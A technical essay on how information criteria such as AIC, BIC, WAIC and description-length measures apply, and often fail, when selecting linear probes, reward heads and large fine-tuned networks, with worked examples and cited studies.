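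| Condition | Log-linear word-sense classifier | Linear probe | Linear reward head, frozen features | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent observations | Roughly | Yes for one example per prompt, no for one per token | Not if pairs share prompts or responses | Not if pairs share prompts or responses |
| n much larger than k | Only with small cliques | Often not | Borderline at 80,000 pairs | No |
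| Unique, well-behaved optimum | Not where cells are empty | Yes, unless a probe can separate the classes perfectly | Yes, unless a head can rank every pair correctly | No |
| Maximum-likelihood fit | Yes | Only without weight decay or early stopping | Only without weight decay or early stopping | Rarely |
| New data from the same source | Yes in the 1997 test | Seldom in deployment | Not once a policy trains against it | Not once a policy trains against it |

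The log-linear classifiers, which include Pedersen's decomposable models, come closest to the textbook case, but even they don't fit it everywhere. A clique of the sense and two part-of-speech tags has 6 × 25 × 25 = 3,750 cells, more than the 2,100 training sentences for "interest", so some cells must be empty. Each empty cell has a fitted probability of zero, the lowest value permitted, so the log-likelihood isn't shaped like a parabola there. Pedersen sensibly left such parameters out of the count, but the theory behind the penalty still doesn't apply.

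Dependence between observations is easy to overlook with probes. Suppose someone labels 1,000 prompts, gives every token its prompt's label, and counts 100 tokens per prompt as 100,000 examples. If all the tokens in a prompt carried the same information, the log-likelihood would be 100 times as large, and so would its overstatement. The right penalty would then be 100 nats per parameter, but AIC would still subtract 1, and BIC's penalty would rise only from 3.5 nats to 5.8. Real tokens from the same prompt carry partly different information, so the right penalty is between 1 and 100 nats, but counting prompts instead of tokens is safer. Preference data have a milder version of this problem when one response appears in several pairs.

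A constant that a reward head adds to every score should not count as a parameter, because comparisons determine only relative rewards.

The formulas give absurd results for a fine-tuned network. Skywork's smaller reward model has 8 billion parameters and about 82,000 training pairs, so AIC's penalty would be 8 billion nats. No model could improve on coin-tossing by more than 57,000 nats on those pairs, so AIC would rank coin-tossing above the reward model. Chen and colleagues call both criteria ill-defined here, because infinitely many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly and the likelihood has no single peak to expand around. Ohzeki (2026) adds in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* that the standard theory assumes training has reached its optimum, which large training runs rarely do. Networks are also singular models, so even with more data the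 log-likelihood would not become approximately quadratic around a peak, as the formulas require.

### Finding the true model or predicting well

Even where the penalties are valid, AIC and BIC have different purposes. A criterion is consistent if the probability that it picks the true model approaches 1 as the sample grows. The true model is the smallest candidate that can reproduce the process behind the data. A criterion is efficient if the ratio of its chosen model's prediction error to the best candidate's approaches 1 as the sample grows. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023) review which criterion has which property in *Information criteria for model selection*.

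If the true model is among the candidates, only BIC is consistent. Both criteria eventually reject a model that leaves out a real effect, because its fit falls behind in proportion to n. But AIC's threshold for adding a parameter is fixed, so worthless parameters continue to clear it however much data there is, as in Xu and colleagues' simulations. BIC's penalty grows with n and eventually exceeds almost any gain from fitting noise.

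Now suppose that no candidate is true, as when someone fits polynomials to an exponential curve. Every extra degree brings the fit closer, and more data justify a higher degree. AIC is efficient in this setting, but BIC is not, because it keeps choosing polynomials that are too simple. Probes look much more like this case, since hardly anyone believes that the harmfulness of a request follows an exact logistic law in 4,096 activations.

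Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that no penalty can combine BIC's consistency with AIC's worst-case prediction performance. The worst-case prediction error of any consistent criterion shrinks more slowly than the best achievable rate, which AIC attains. Bayesian model averaging has the same limitation.

BIC can do badly when an effect is real but small for the size of the sample. At 80,000 pairs, it keeps a weight only if the estimate is at least 3.4 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.4 for AIC. If a weight's true value is 2.5 standard errors, BIC drops it about 80% of the time. Dropping it adds 3.1 nats of loss on a fresh sample of the same size, while keeping and estimating it adds half a nat on average. BIC's threshold rises with n, and an effect can always fall just below it, so the worst-case loss grows without limit relative to the best achievable.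 *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) extends this result from regression to a simple choice between one and two clusters.

How much this conflict matters depends on whether such effects occur. Casella (2009) showed in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* that the conflict disappears once a particular set of parameter values is excluded. Zhang and colleagues also describe a "bridge criterion" that is efficient whether or not a candidate is true, and consistent if one is. Efficiency concerns one fixed process as data accumulate, whereas Yang's worst case may be a different process at each sample size, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a person choosing a probe has one sample of one size, and among thousands of activations there are probably many whose effects are just too weak for BIC to select, so Yang's result describes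 a practical drawback for that person.

BIC's guarantee also weakens when every candidate is wrong. Nguyen and Hirose (2026), in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*, studied factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones. They observe that two wrong models can be equally good in the long run and yet make different predictions. With n examples, the difference between their log-likelihoods then varies by an amount proportional to √n, which grows faster than a penalty proportional to ln n. Suppose two probes are equally good overall but typically differ by 0.1 nats on any one example. Over 80,000 examples, their log-likelihoods will differ by around 28 nats by chance, which is five times BIC's penalty for one parameter. Either probe would serve equally well as a monitor, but anyone who treats BIC's choice as evidence of where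 in the network a property resides could be misled.

### AIC and cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation fits a model n times, omitting a different example each time, and adds up the log-probabilities that each fit assigns to its omitted example. *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion* (Stone, 1977) proved that in large samples this total ranks models the same way AIC does.

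Leaving out one example shifts the fitted parameters by about 1/n times J⁻¹ times the example's slope, which lowers that example's log-probability by about 1/n times slopeᵀ J⁻¹ slope. Summed over all the examples, the drop is about trace(I J⁻¹). This is Takeuchi's penalty, which equals AIC's only if the model is true. Leave-one-out therefore gives a better correction than AIC when the model is wrong, and it doesn't require estimating a matrix.

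Cross-validation also works for models that have no meaningful parameter count, so it can compare a linear probe with a fine-tuned network. Its disadvantage is that it requires many fits. Refitting a linear probe a thousand times is quick, but fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model 82,000 times is impractical, so builders of large models set aside a single held-out sample instead.

When held-out data are plentiful, AIC adds very little to the choice between candidates. A held-out log-likelihood requires only new data like those the model will run on. It doesn't depend on a quadratic approximation, a parameter count or a maximum-likelihood fit. AIC does let researchers train on every label, which is useful with 500 labels but makes almost no difference with 80,000.

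AIC's theory does provide a useful check, though, because it predicts that the average log-likelihood per example should be k/n higher on the training data than on held-out data. For a reward head with 4,096 weights and 80,000 training pairs, the gap should be 0.051 nats per pair. If the log-probabilities of single pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.5, then 5,000 held-out pairs are enough to measure the gap to within about 0.007. A measured gap of 0.02 or 0.10 would show that one nat per weight is the wrong penalty for that head.

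### When the maximum-likelihood fit does not exist

With enough features, a linear probe or reward head that uses logistic regression has no maximum-likelihood fit. If some set of weights puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary, doubling the weights makes every correct prediction more confident, which raises the log-likelihood. With repeated doubling, the log-likelihood approaches zero, its upper limit, but never reaches it, so there is no peak at which to fit a parabola.

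Perfect separation can happen even when the labels are pure noise. Thomas Cover showed in the 1960s that, for balanced random labels, the chance of perfect separation is one half when there are twice as many examples as features, and that it drops abruptly from near-certain to near-impossible around that point. With 4,096 features, the chance is about 98% at 8,000 examples, 50% at 8,192, and about 1% at 8,400.

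*The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur, Chen and Candès, 2017) gives a short geometrical argument for the factor of two. The scores that p weights can produce on n examples form a p-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space. Separation requires this subspace to pass through the region where every score has the correct sign. For this purpose the region behaves like a subspace of dimension n/2, and two randomly placed subspaces meet if their dimensions sum to more than n. Separation is therefore likely when p exceeds n/2.

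AIC can favour a probe that has memorised noise. If a probe with 4,096 weights separates 8,000 random labels, its log-likelihood approaches zero and its AIC approaches 8,192, which is lower than the 11,090 for tossing a coin. BIC would choose the coin, because its penalty for 4,096 weights is about 36,800. But even a perfect fit can improve on the coin by at most 11,090, so BIC would reject any probe with that many weights on this much data.

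Real labels make separation more likely because the features carry information about them. Candès and Sur (2018) calculated the boundary for normally distributed features in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*. The boundary falls as the signal gets stronger or the classes become less balanced. If 90% of the labels belong to one class and the features are useless, separation becomes likely once p/n exceeds 0.255, so 4,096 features need about 16,000 examples instead of the 8,200 needed with balanced classes. In their simulations with 4,000 examples, the fit always existed below a ratio of 0.24 and never above 0.28. Imbalance matters for monitors, whose training data may contain few harmful requests. Activations are not normally distributed, but *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) establishes the same kind of threshold for a wider family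 of feature distributions.

The classical theory can be inaccurate even when there is enough data for the fit to exist. Textbooks often recommend five or ten examples per parameter. Sur and Candès (2018) tested the lower figure in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression*, using 4,000 simulated examples and 800 features. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large. An error of that size would turn a true preference probability of 88% into an estimate of around 95%. For features with no effect, the fitted weights had a standard deviation of 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the classical formula. A significance test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them 10.8% of the time.

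The same distortion affects AIC's threshold. Sur and colleagues found that, with random labels and a ratio of 0.3, a worthless feature improves the fit by about 1.5 times as much as the classical theory predicts, so it would exceed AIC's threshold of 1 nat about one time in four instead of one in six. Any ratio above zero causes some inflation, so a reward head with 4,096 weights and 80,000 pairs is affected too, though much less. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the corrected theory to correlated features, which are more realistic for activations.

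*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) shows that these corrections apply only where the maximum-likelihood fit exists. Where it doesn't, people who train probes keep the weights finite by adding weight decay, which penalises large weights, or by stopping the training early. Either method produces a usable probe, but its weights are no longer the maximum-likelihood values. The data also no longer determine all the weights freely, so 4,096 is no longer the right number to use in the penalty.

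## Measuring complexity when the candidates are large networks

AIC would rank coin-tossing above Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, however well that model fits. For any given number of labels, the same comparison gives the largest model that each criterion could rank above coin-tossing.

### The most that a model can gain

On n balanced binary labels, a model's log-likelihood can exceed that of a fair coin by at most n ln 2 nats, or 0.693 nats per label. AIC subtracts one nat per parameter, so it ranks the coin above any model with more than 0.693n parameters. BIC subtracts (ln n)/2 nats per parameter, so its limit is 1.386n / ln n parameters.

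| Preference pairs | Most parameters AIC can accept | Most parameters BIC can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 693 | 200 |
| 80,000 | 55,450 | 9,820 |
| 26 million | 18 million | 2.1 million |

The last row is a realistic upper end for preference data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) mention a curated set of 26 million pairs, which its makers used to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Even the smallest has 33 times as many parameters as AIC allows for that number of pairs. Wang and colleagues themselves trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Even if it were perfect, it would need 13 billion pairs to get a better AIC than a coin flip.

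Small candidates can pass, but only with enough labels. A perfect linear probe with 4,097 parameters (4,096 weights and an intercept) needs about 5,900 examples under AIC and 30,500 under BIC. If only 10% of the examples are harmful, always predicting the base rate does fairly well, so a probe can gain at most 0.325 nats per example and needs about 12,600 examples under AIC. Real candidates are also imperfect. With 80,000 pairs, a linear reward head with 4,096 weights passes BIC only if its average log-probability for the rater's preferred response is above −0.40 nats, which is a typical probability of 67%.

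Comparing only networks of equal size does not help, because the penalties then cancel and both criteria select the network with the best training fit. The penalties are meant to prevent selection on training fit alone.

### Double descent

In the classical picture, adding parameters to a model first lowers test error, because the parameters capture real structure, and then raises it, because they fit noise. Double descent is a second fall in test error that begins once a model has more than enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces reports of it to at least 1989, although it became widely known only after 2019.

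Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, demonstrate double descent with 20 noisy points from the curve sin(5x), to which they fitted polynomials of every degree from 1 to 50. The degree 5 polynomial followed the curve well. Around degree 20, where there are about as many coefficients as points, the polynomial passed through every point but swung wildly between them, and test error peaked. Test error fell again above degree 30.

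This happens because of how Polson and Sokolov chose among perfect fits. At the threshold, only one set of coefficients fits all the points exactly, and it may contain very large numbers. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many sets do, and they took the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Each additional degree gives more sets to choose from, so the smallest sum cannot grow, and smaller coefficients usually mean a smoother curve.

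Parameter count is therefore no longer a reliable guide to error. All polynomials beyond the threshold fit the training data equally well, but the penalty grows with every coefficient. So when the noise level is known, AIC and BIC rank degree 20 above degree 50, although degree 50 predicts better.

This doesn't mean that a larger model is always better. Polson and Sokolov suggest that one can skip model selection, over-parameterise and "get a good model for free", but they describe an improvement over the peak at degree 20, not over degree 5. The second descent also requires a nearly perfect training fit. A reward model trained for one pass on human preferences, some of which contradict each other, may never reach that fit.

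### Counting the directions that the data determine

Both the smallest perfect fit and a probe trained with weight decay have many parameters that the data barely determine. Effective dimensionality, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, is a way to count the others. It uses the curvature of the training loss:

N_eff = Σ μᵢ / (μᵢ + z).

The μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so each one measures how sharply the loss curves along one direction in parameter space. The constant z reflects the strength of the prior or weight decay. A direction counts as almost one parameter when its μ is far above z, and as almost none when its μ is far below z. For example, if z = 1 and the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, the four parameters count as about 2.4.

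This sum can replace the raw count for a linear probe with weight decay. Statisticians call it the effective degrees of freedom and have long used it to estimate how much better a regularised linear model fits its training data than new data.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied the idea to deep networks. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, at increasing widths on CIFAR-100 images and reproduced double descent in the test loss. Among the networks with nearly zero training loss, effective dimensionality followed the test loss closely, even though they calculated the dimensionality from training data alone. Wider networks had more parameters but a lower effective dimensionality.

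They also illustrated undetermined directions in a small classifier with 2,181 parameters. Moving the parameters about 10 units along the 500 flattest directions left every point's label unchanged, while moving them only 0.1 along the three steepest directions changed the decision boundary substantially.

Effective dimensionality has several weaknesses as a way to choose between networks. Maddox and colleagues recommend the model with the lower value when two models have the same training error, but they don't say how to weigh effective dimensionality against fit when the errors differ. They calculated only 100 eigenvalues for ResNet18, and since each contributes at most one, the estimate could not exceed 100. The measure also depends on how the network is parameterised. In a network with ReLU units, doubling the weights into a layer and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction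 unchanged but alters the curvature. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parameterisation, which rules out choosing between, say, a reward model built on Llama and one built on Gemma.

### Criteria for models with more parameters than labels

The interpolating information criterion, from Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, returns to BIC's original target, the marginal likelihood. To get around the lack of a single peak in the log-likelihood, Hodgkinson and colleagues average over predictions instead of parameters. They give each possible list of predictions on the training set the combined prior weight of all the parameter settings that produce it. The marginal likelihood is unchanged, but the problem now has as many dimensions as there are labels, and its likelihood has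 one peak. Laplace's approximation then gives

IIC = ln ln(π(θ₀)/π(θ*)) + (1/N) ln det(DDᵀ) + (1/N) ln K − ln N.

Here N is the number of labels, π is the prior density, θ₀ is the point where the prior is highest, and θ* is the point where it is highest among the perfect fits. D contains the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters, and K corrects for the curvature of the set of perfect fits. A lower score is better. For a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, the first term is the logarithm of the squared length of θ*, apart from a constant, so small weights improve the score, as they do in the polynomial example. The second term is larger when small changes in the parameters cause large changes in the predictions. The formula has no penalty per parameter.

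The derivation does not cover most probes and reward models, because it assumes a loss such as squared error, where a perfect fit means that each prediction equals its label. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a perfect fit only requires the preferred response to score higher. Hodgkinson and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest instead training classifiers on the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

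Chen and colleagues avoid Laplace's approximation altogether. They study the Gibbs algorithm, which draws parameters at random with a probability proportional to the prior times exp(−β × average training loss). When β equals n and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is a draw from the Bayesian posterior. Two exact equations hold for it:

expected test loss − expected training loss = I / β

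−(1/n) ln(marginal likelihood) = average training loss + D / n.

The term I measures how strongly the drawn parameters depend on the particular training sample. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior, measures how far the data have moved the parameters. The Gibbs-based AIC adds I/β to the training loss, and the Gibbs-based BIC adds D/n. With k parameters and plenty of data, the two penalties approach the classical values per observation, k/n and (k ln n)/(2n). The exact versions remain valid when k is larger than n.

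Chen and colleagues tested information criteria on a two-layer network whose first layer was fixed at random values, using 200 training examples. Test error peaked at 200 parameters, then fell below the lowest error of the smaller models as more parameters were added. Classical BIC favoured a medium-sized model, while the Gibbs-based BIC favoured a large one. Chen and colleagues did not develop the Gibbs-based AIC further for this setting, because validation data can estimate the same quantity as that criterion.

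### WAIC and WBIC

Sumio Watanabe developed two criteria that work for singular models, in which different parameter values can give the same predictions. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) has the same aim as AIC:

WAIC = −Σ ln E[p(xᵢ)] + Σ Var[ln p(xᵢ)].

E and Var are the mean and variance over parameter values drawn from the posterior, and p(xᵢ) is the probability of the i-th observation under a given draw. The first sum measures misfit, and the second is a penalty that grows as these probabilities vary more between draws. A redundant parameter changes no probability, so it adds nothing to the penalty. In a regular model, the penalty approaches Takeuchi's.

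The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) has the same aim as BIC. In the form that Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, give, it is

WBIC = E_β[−Σ ln p(xᵢ)], with β = 1 / ln n.

E_β is an average over a flattened posterior, in which the log-likelihood has only β times its usual weight, or 14% at n = 1,000. Flattening spreads out the draws, so on average they fit worse than the best parameter values. If the log-likelihood is quadratic, each parameter adds an average of 1/(2β) nats of misfit. Since β = 1/ln n, this equals (ln n)/2, which is BIC's penalty per parameter. In a singular model, the redundant directions add less, and the total is λ ln n, where λ is the learning coefficient.

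In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to halve the remaining excess loss. In a regular model, halving the excess loss narrows the acceptable range of each parameter by a factor of √2, which takes half a bit per parameter, so λ is k/2 for a model with k parameters. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller than k/2. Takio and Suzuki give the example of fitting a mixture of two bell curves to data from a single one. The mixture has three parameters, so BIC in effect assumes a λ of 1.5, but the correct value is 0.75.

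### A model that depends only on a product

The smallest singular example has two parameters, a and b, which affect the predictions only through their product. Suppose the observations have mean ab and variance 1, and the true product is zero. The BIC penalty for two parameters is ln n, which is 6.9 nats at n = 1,000.

Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct, so the correct settings form a cross. The excess loss per observation is a²b²/2. To find λ, one looks for coordinates in which the excess loss is a product of powers, as it already is here. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, state the rule: λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/q over the coordinates, where q is the coordinate's exponent and h comes from any change of coordinates made along the way. Here q is 2 and h is 0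 for both a and b, so λ = ½. The multiplicity m, the number of coordinates that tie for the smallest value, is 2. Watanabe's general penalty is

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n,

plus a constant. At n = 1,000 this is 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5 nats.

If the prior on a and b is uniform between −1 and 1 and the sample mean is zero, the integral gives an exact penalty of 1.8 nats. The constant is therefore about 0.3, and BIC's penalty is 5 nats too large.

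An ordinary model with one parameter c for the mean, also spread evenly between −1 and 1, has an exact penalty of 3.2 nats. The two-parameter model is thus simpler, although both allow the same range of means. This is because a product of two random numbers is often close to zero. It falls within 0.1 of zero 33% of the time, compared with 10% for a single number, so the product model's prior already favours the truth. BIC ranks the models the other way, with penalties of 6.9 nats for the product and 3.5 for the single parameter.

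If the true product were 0.5, the correct settings would form smooth curves that don't cross. The multiplicity would be 1, and the penalty would be half of ln n, or 3.5 nats, plus a constant. The right penalty therefore depends on the unknown truth as well as on the model, and a fixed penalty per parameter can't account for that.

The exact value of λ is rarely known. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues published what they describe as the first algorithm that finds it whenever the excess loss behaves like a polynomial in two parameters. They found that adding layers to some small networks with shared weights lowers λ. For networks of practical size, researchers have to estimate λ.

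### Description length and compressed language models

A two-part code gives λ a more concrete meaning. The sender transmits a description of a model, then the data encoded with the model's probabilities. A more precise description lengthens the first message but shortens the second. For a regular model, the best compromise is to round each parameter to a grid with spacing of about 1/√n. This takes ½ ln n nats per parameter, the same as BIC's penalty.

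*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extended this to singular models. Its code gives the shortest descriptions to the distributions that occupy the most volume in parameter space, because specifying the parameters roughly is enough to identify them. The paper proved that the code exceeds the ideal length by the penalty in the product example, λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n, plus a bounded amount. The proof assumes independent observations and a model that can reproduce the true distribution exactly.

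To see whether real networks behave this way, they compressed models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values and recorded the smallest number that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats. They did this at many points in training and compared the result with an estimate of λ at each point. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more distinct values. Over selected stretches of training, the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98.

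That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise steadily during training and would correlate strongly even if they had little else in common. The fits also leave out the checkpoints that did not lie on the line. A second compression method, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones, gave a looser relationship that flattened out late in training for the largest model. The experiments support the claim that λ and compressibility are correlated within one training run, but they don't test whether λ can rank two finished models of different designs, as someone choosing a reward model would need it to.

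### How well can anyone estimate the learning coefficient?

The usual estimator adds noise to gradient descent so that the weights wander around their trained values, then measures how much worse the loss is on average. A spring-like term keeps the weights from wandering too far, and the estimate depends on how strong that term is. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the trained model fixed and varied only the sampler. The estimated λ changed in proportion to the logarithm of the spring-like term's strength.

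 Without a known true value, there is no way to tell which setting is right.

The plain version of the sampler can also return plausible but wrong values when its steps are too large, according to *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of sampling methods. In that benchmark, a version that adapts the step size for each weight gave steadier estimates and returned obvious error values when it failed.

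For language models, the absolute estimates of λ are not believable. Urdshals and colleagues obtained values in the hundreds for networks with millions to billions of parameters, and they list this among the method's serious problems. Taken literally, a λ of 500 would mean that 500 more bits, spread over 6.9 billion weights, would be enough to halve the excess loss. Computing time is a smaller obstacle than accuracy, since a single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

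In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined what goes wrong in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. With the standard spring, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer described the trained network. A spring strong enough to preserve the predictions produced an estimate that reflected only the prior. To address this, they varied one attention head or layer block at a time and discarded draws outside a region where predictions stay the same.

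Their analysis also shows that where the loss is close to a parabola, the estimate equals half the effective dimensionality, MacKay's effective number of parameters, so it measures curvature there. As of late 2026, then, researchers can follow changes in λ within one language model under fixed settings, but they cannot estimate its value reliably enough to replace k/2 in BIC. The sampling can still be useful for purposes that don't require a correct λ. For example, Wang and colleagues used it on their 9-billion-parameter reward model to work out which preference pairs encouraged a bias towards long, heavily formatted answers.

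### Does the marginal likelihood predict test error?

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation, and that large networks seem to defy the old principles only because people measure complexity by counting parameters. He recommends a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions, and illustrates it with a polynomial of degree 15 that has heavier penalties on the coefficients of higher powers. In his simulations, this polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, at every sample size and for all three target curves.

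The formal part of his case is a bound that is decades old. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where P is the prior probability of the chosen model, fixed before anyone sees the data. If the model compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The number of parameters matters only through the size of the file. Wilson cites a bound of this family that guarantees an error below 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 images for a network with millions of parameters.

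Suppose we apply the bound to a reward model trained on 80,000 independent pairs, with δ = 0.05, and treat the pretrained network as fixed in advance, so that only the fine-tuning needs describing. A head of 4,096 weights at 16 bits each gives a margin of 53 percentage points over the training error, which is useless. But fine-tuning may need far fewer numbers. Urdshals and colleagues cite an experiment in which adjusting 200 parameters was enough for a model with 335 million to reach 90% of its full performance on a task. Two hundred numbers at 16 bits each would reduce the margin to 12 points. That would be a real guarantee for a very large network, but far too loose to separate two reward models whose accuracies differ by one or two points.

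The marginal likelihood corresponds to a bound of the same family, but its ability to rank candidates is more doubtful. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, test error had a second descent, but the Gibbs-based BIC, which tracks the marginal likelihood in that experiment, did not. Test error and the Gibbs-based BIC also responded differently to changes in the prior. Chen and colleagues note that Lotfi and colleagues observed a similar mismatch in 2022 for models trained in the ordinary way.

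One source of the mismatch is that the marginal likelihood gives early predictions, made with almost no data, as much weight as late ones. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the first observation under the prior, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose two models estimate the mean of 1,000 observations with variance 1, and the mean is near zero. The first model's prior has a standard deviation of 1, and the second's has a standard deviation of 100. After 1,000 observations, their predictions for the next one are practically identical, but the second model's log marginal likelihood is 4.6 nats lower, which makes its marginal likelihood 100 times smaller. The difference comes entirely from the second model's poor predictions at the start. A score that left out the early predictions would avoid this, and it would amount to a held-out log-likelihood.

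Defenders of the marginal likelihood reply that the prior is at fault. Polson and Sokolov argue that a preference for simpler models does not conflict with double descent, since a model with many parameters can have low error if its prior on them is suitable. Wilson makes a similar point about a well-known textbook example in which the marginal likelihood is highest for a polynomial of medium degree. He attributes this to a prior that treats all coefficients alike, and says that a prior favouring low-order terms could have led to a polynomial of any degree. Wilson also co-wrote the 2022 critique, but the two positions are compatible because a bound can explain why a large network generalises even if it does not rank two good networks correctly.

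The reply is sound in theory but offers little help with the choice itself, because nobody knows the right prior for a reward model's weights. Low complexity also doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the intended rule. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data on which checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets also gave perfect results. The two rules give different answers for a string such as ")(". At equal loss, the posterior favours whichever solution has the lower λ, whether or not the developer wanted it. Wang and Murfet changed how many networks learned each rule by reweighting the training examples, which suggests that for this kind of error the choice of data matters more than the choice of penalty.

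## Choosing a probe's form and layer

A linear probe on a large language model has a few thousand weights, so an ordinary computer can refit it many times. Whoever trains a probe must choose which layer to read, whether to make the probe linear or nonlinear, and how strongly to penalise large weights. These choices depend on what the probe is for. A developer who wants to flag harmful requests with few mistakes needs accuracy on new data and can ignore how much of the computation happens in the probe rather than the network. A researcher who wants to know what the network represents, for example whether it has computed each word's part of speech by layer 5, can't ignore that division, because a strong probe may reach high accuracy on a property that the network itself never computed.

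### Control tasks

The activations at a word usually reveal which word it is. A flexible probe can therefore memorise the most common part of speech of each word in its training data and look it up, even if the network does nothing to separate nouns from verbs. If the activations preserved the whole input text, a large enough probe with enough labels could learn anything a reader could work out from the text.

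In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it in every sentence, so "bank" might always be tagged as an adverb. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang advised choosing the probe's size and training settings to maximise selectivity.

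A control task assigns random labels to items that must appear in both the training and the test data. Words recur in this way, but the same request for help with a cyberattack seldom appears twice, and no probe can beat chance on random labels for requests that weren't in its training data. A control for a probe that detects such requests would have to assign the random labels to something that does recur, such as topics or prompt templates.

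Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed how misleading accuracy can be. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer (layer 0) and two layers above it that use context. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 950,028 newspaper words with 45 possible tags. At layer 0, the probe correctly predicted 93.7% of the real tags and 96.3% of the random ones, so its selectivity was negative.

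Layer 0 gives a word the same activations in every sentence. A random tag depends only on the word, but the real tag of a word like "run" also depends on the sentence. Once a probe has memorised the random tags, it can therefore predict them from layer 0 more easily than the real ones, but accuracy does not measure how much the probe had to memorise.

### Counting the cost in bits

Voita and Titov measured this by treating the probe as a means of communication. A sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same trained probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the message must also convey it in some way. Voita and Titov used two codes that do this.

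The online code never transmits any weights:

1. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure.
2. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ 45 = 5.5 bits each. For the ELMo data, this is 950 labels and about 5,200 bits.
3. Both train a probe on those labels, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the labels up to the 0.2% mark.
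4. Both retrain on everything sent so far and continue in blocks that roughly double in size. In the last step, a probe trained on half the labels encodes the other half.

The code length is the sum of the probe's losses on labels it has not yet seen, at ten training set sizes. A probe that learns the task from few examples gives a short code. The ten training sets together contain about as many examples as the full data set, so the calculation takes roughly as much compute as one extra training run.

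The variational code transmits the weights explicitly but only as precisely as the data justify. The two parties agree on a prior α for the weights, and the sender fits a distribution β over weights instead of a single setting. The code length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)].

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights θ, measured by how far β departs from the prior. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the labels yᵢ given the activations xᵢ, averaged over β. Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its fitted value is 0.5. Encoding the weight takes 9.4 bits if the data determine it to within 0.001, but only 0.6 bits if they leave it uncertain by 0.5.

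The table gives Voita and Titov's results for the real tags, then for the random tags. Code lengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but both codes are much shorter for the real tags. At layer 1, the variational code is more than five times as long for the random tags as for the real ones. The variational method also prunes units that the probe does not need. The layer 1 probes started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. After pruning, the probe for real tags had 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, while the probe for random tags had 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units.

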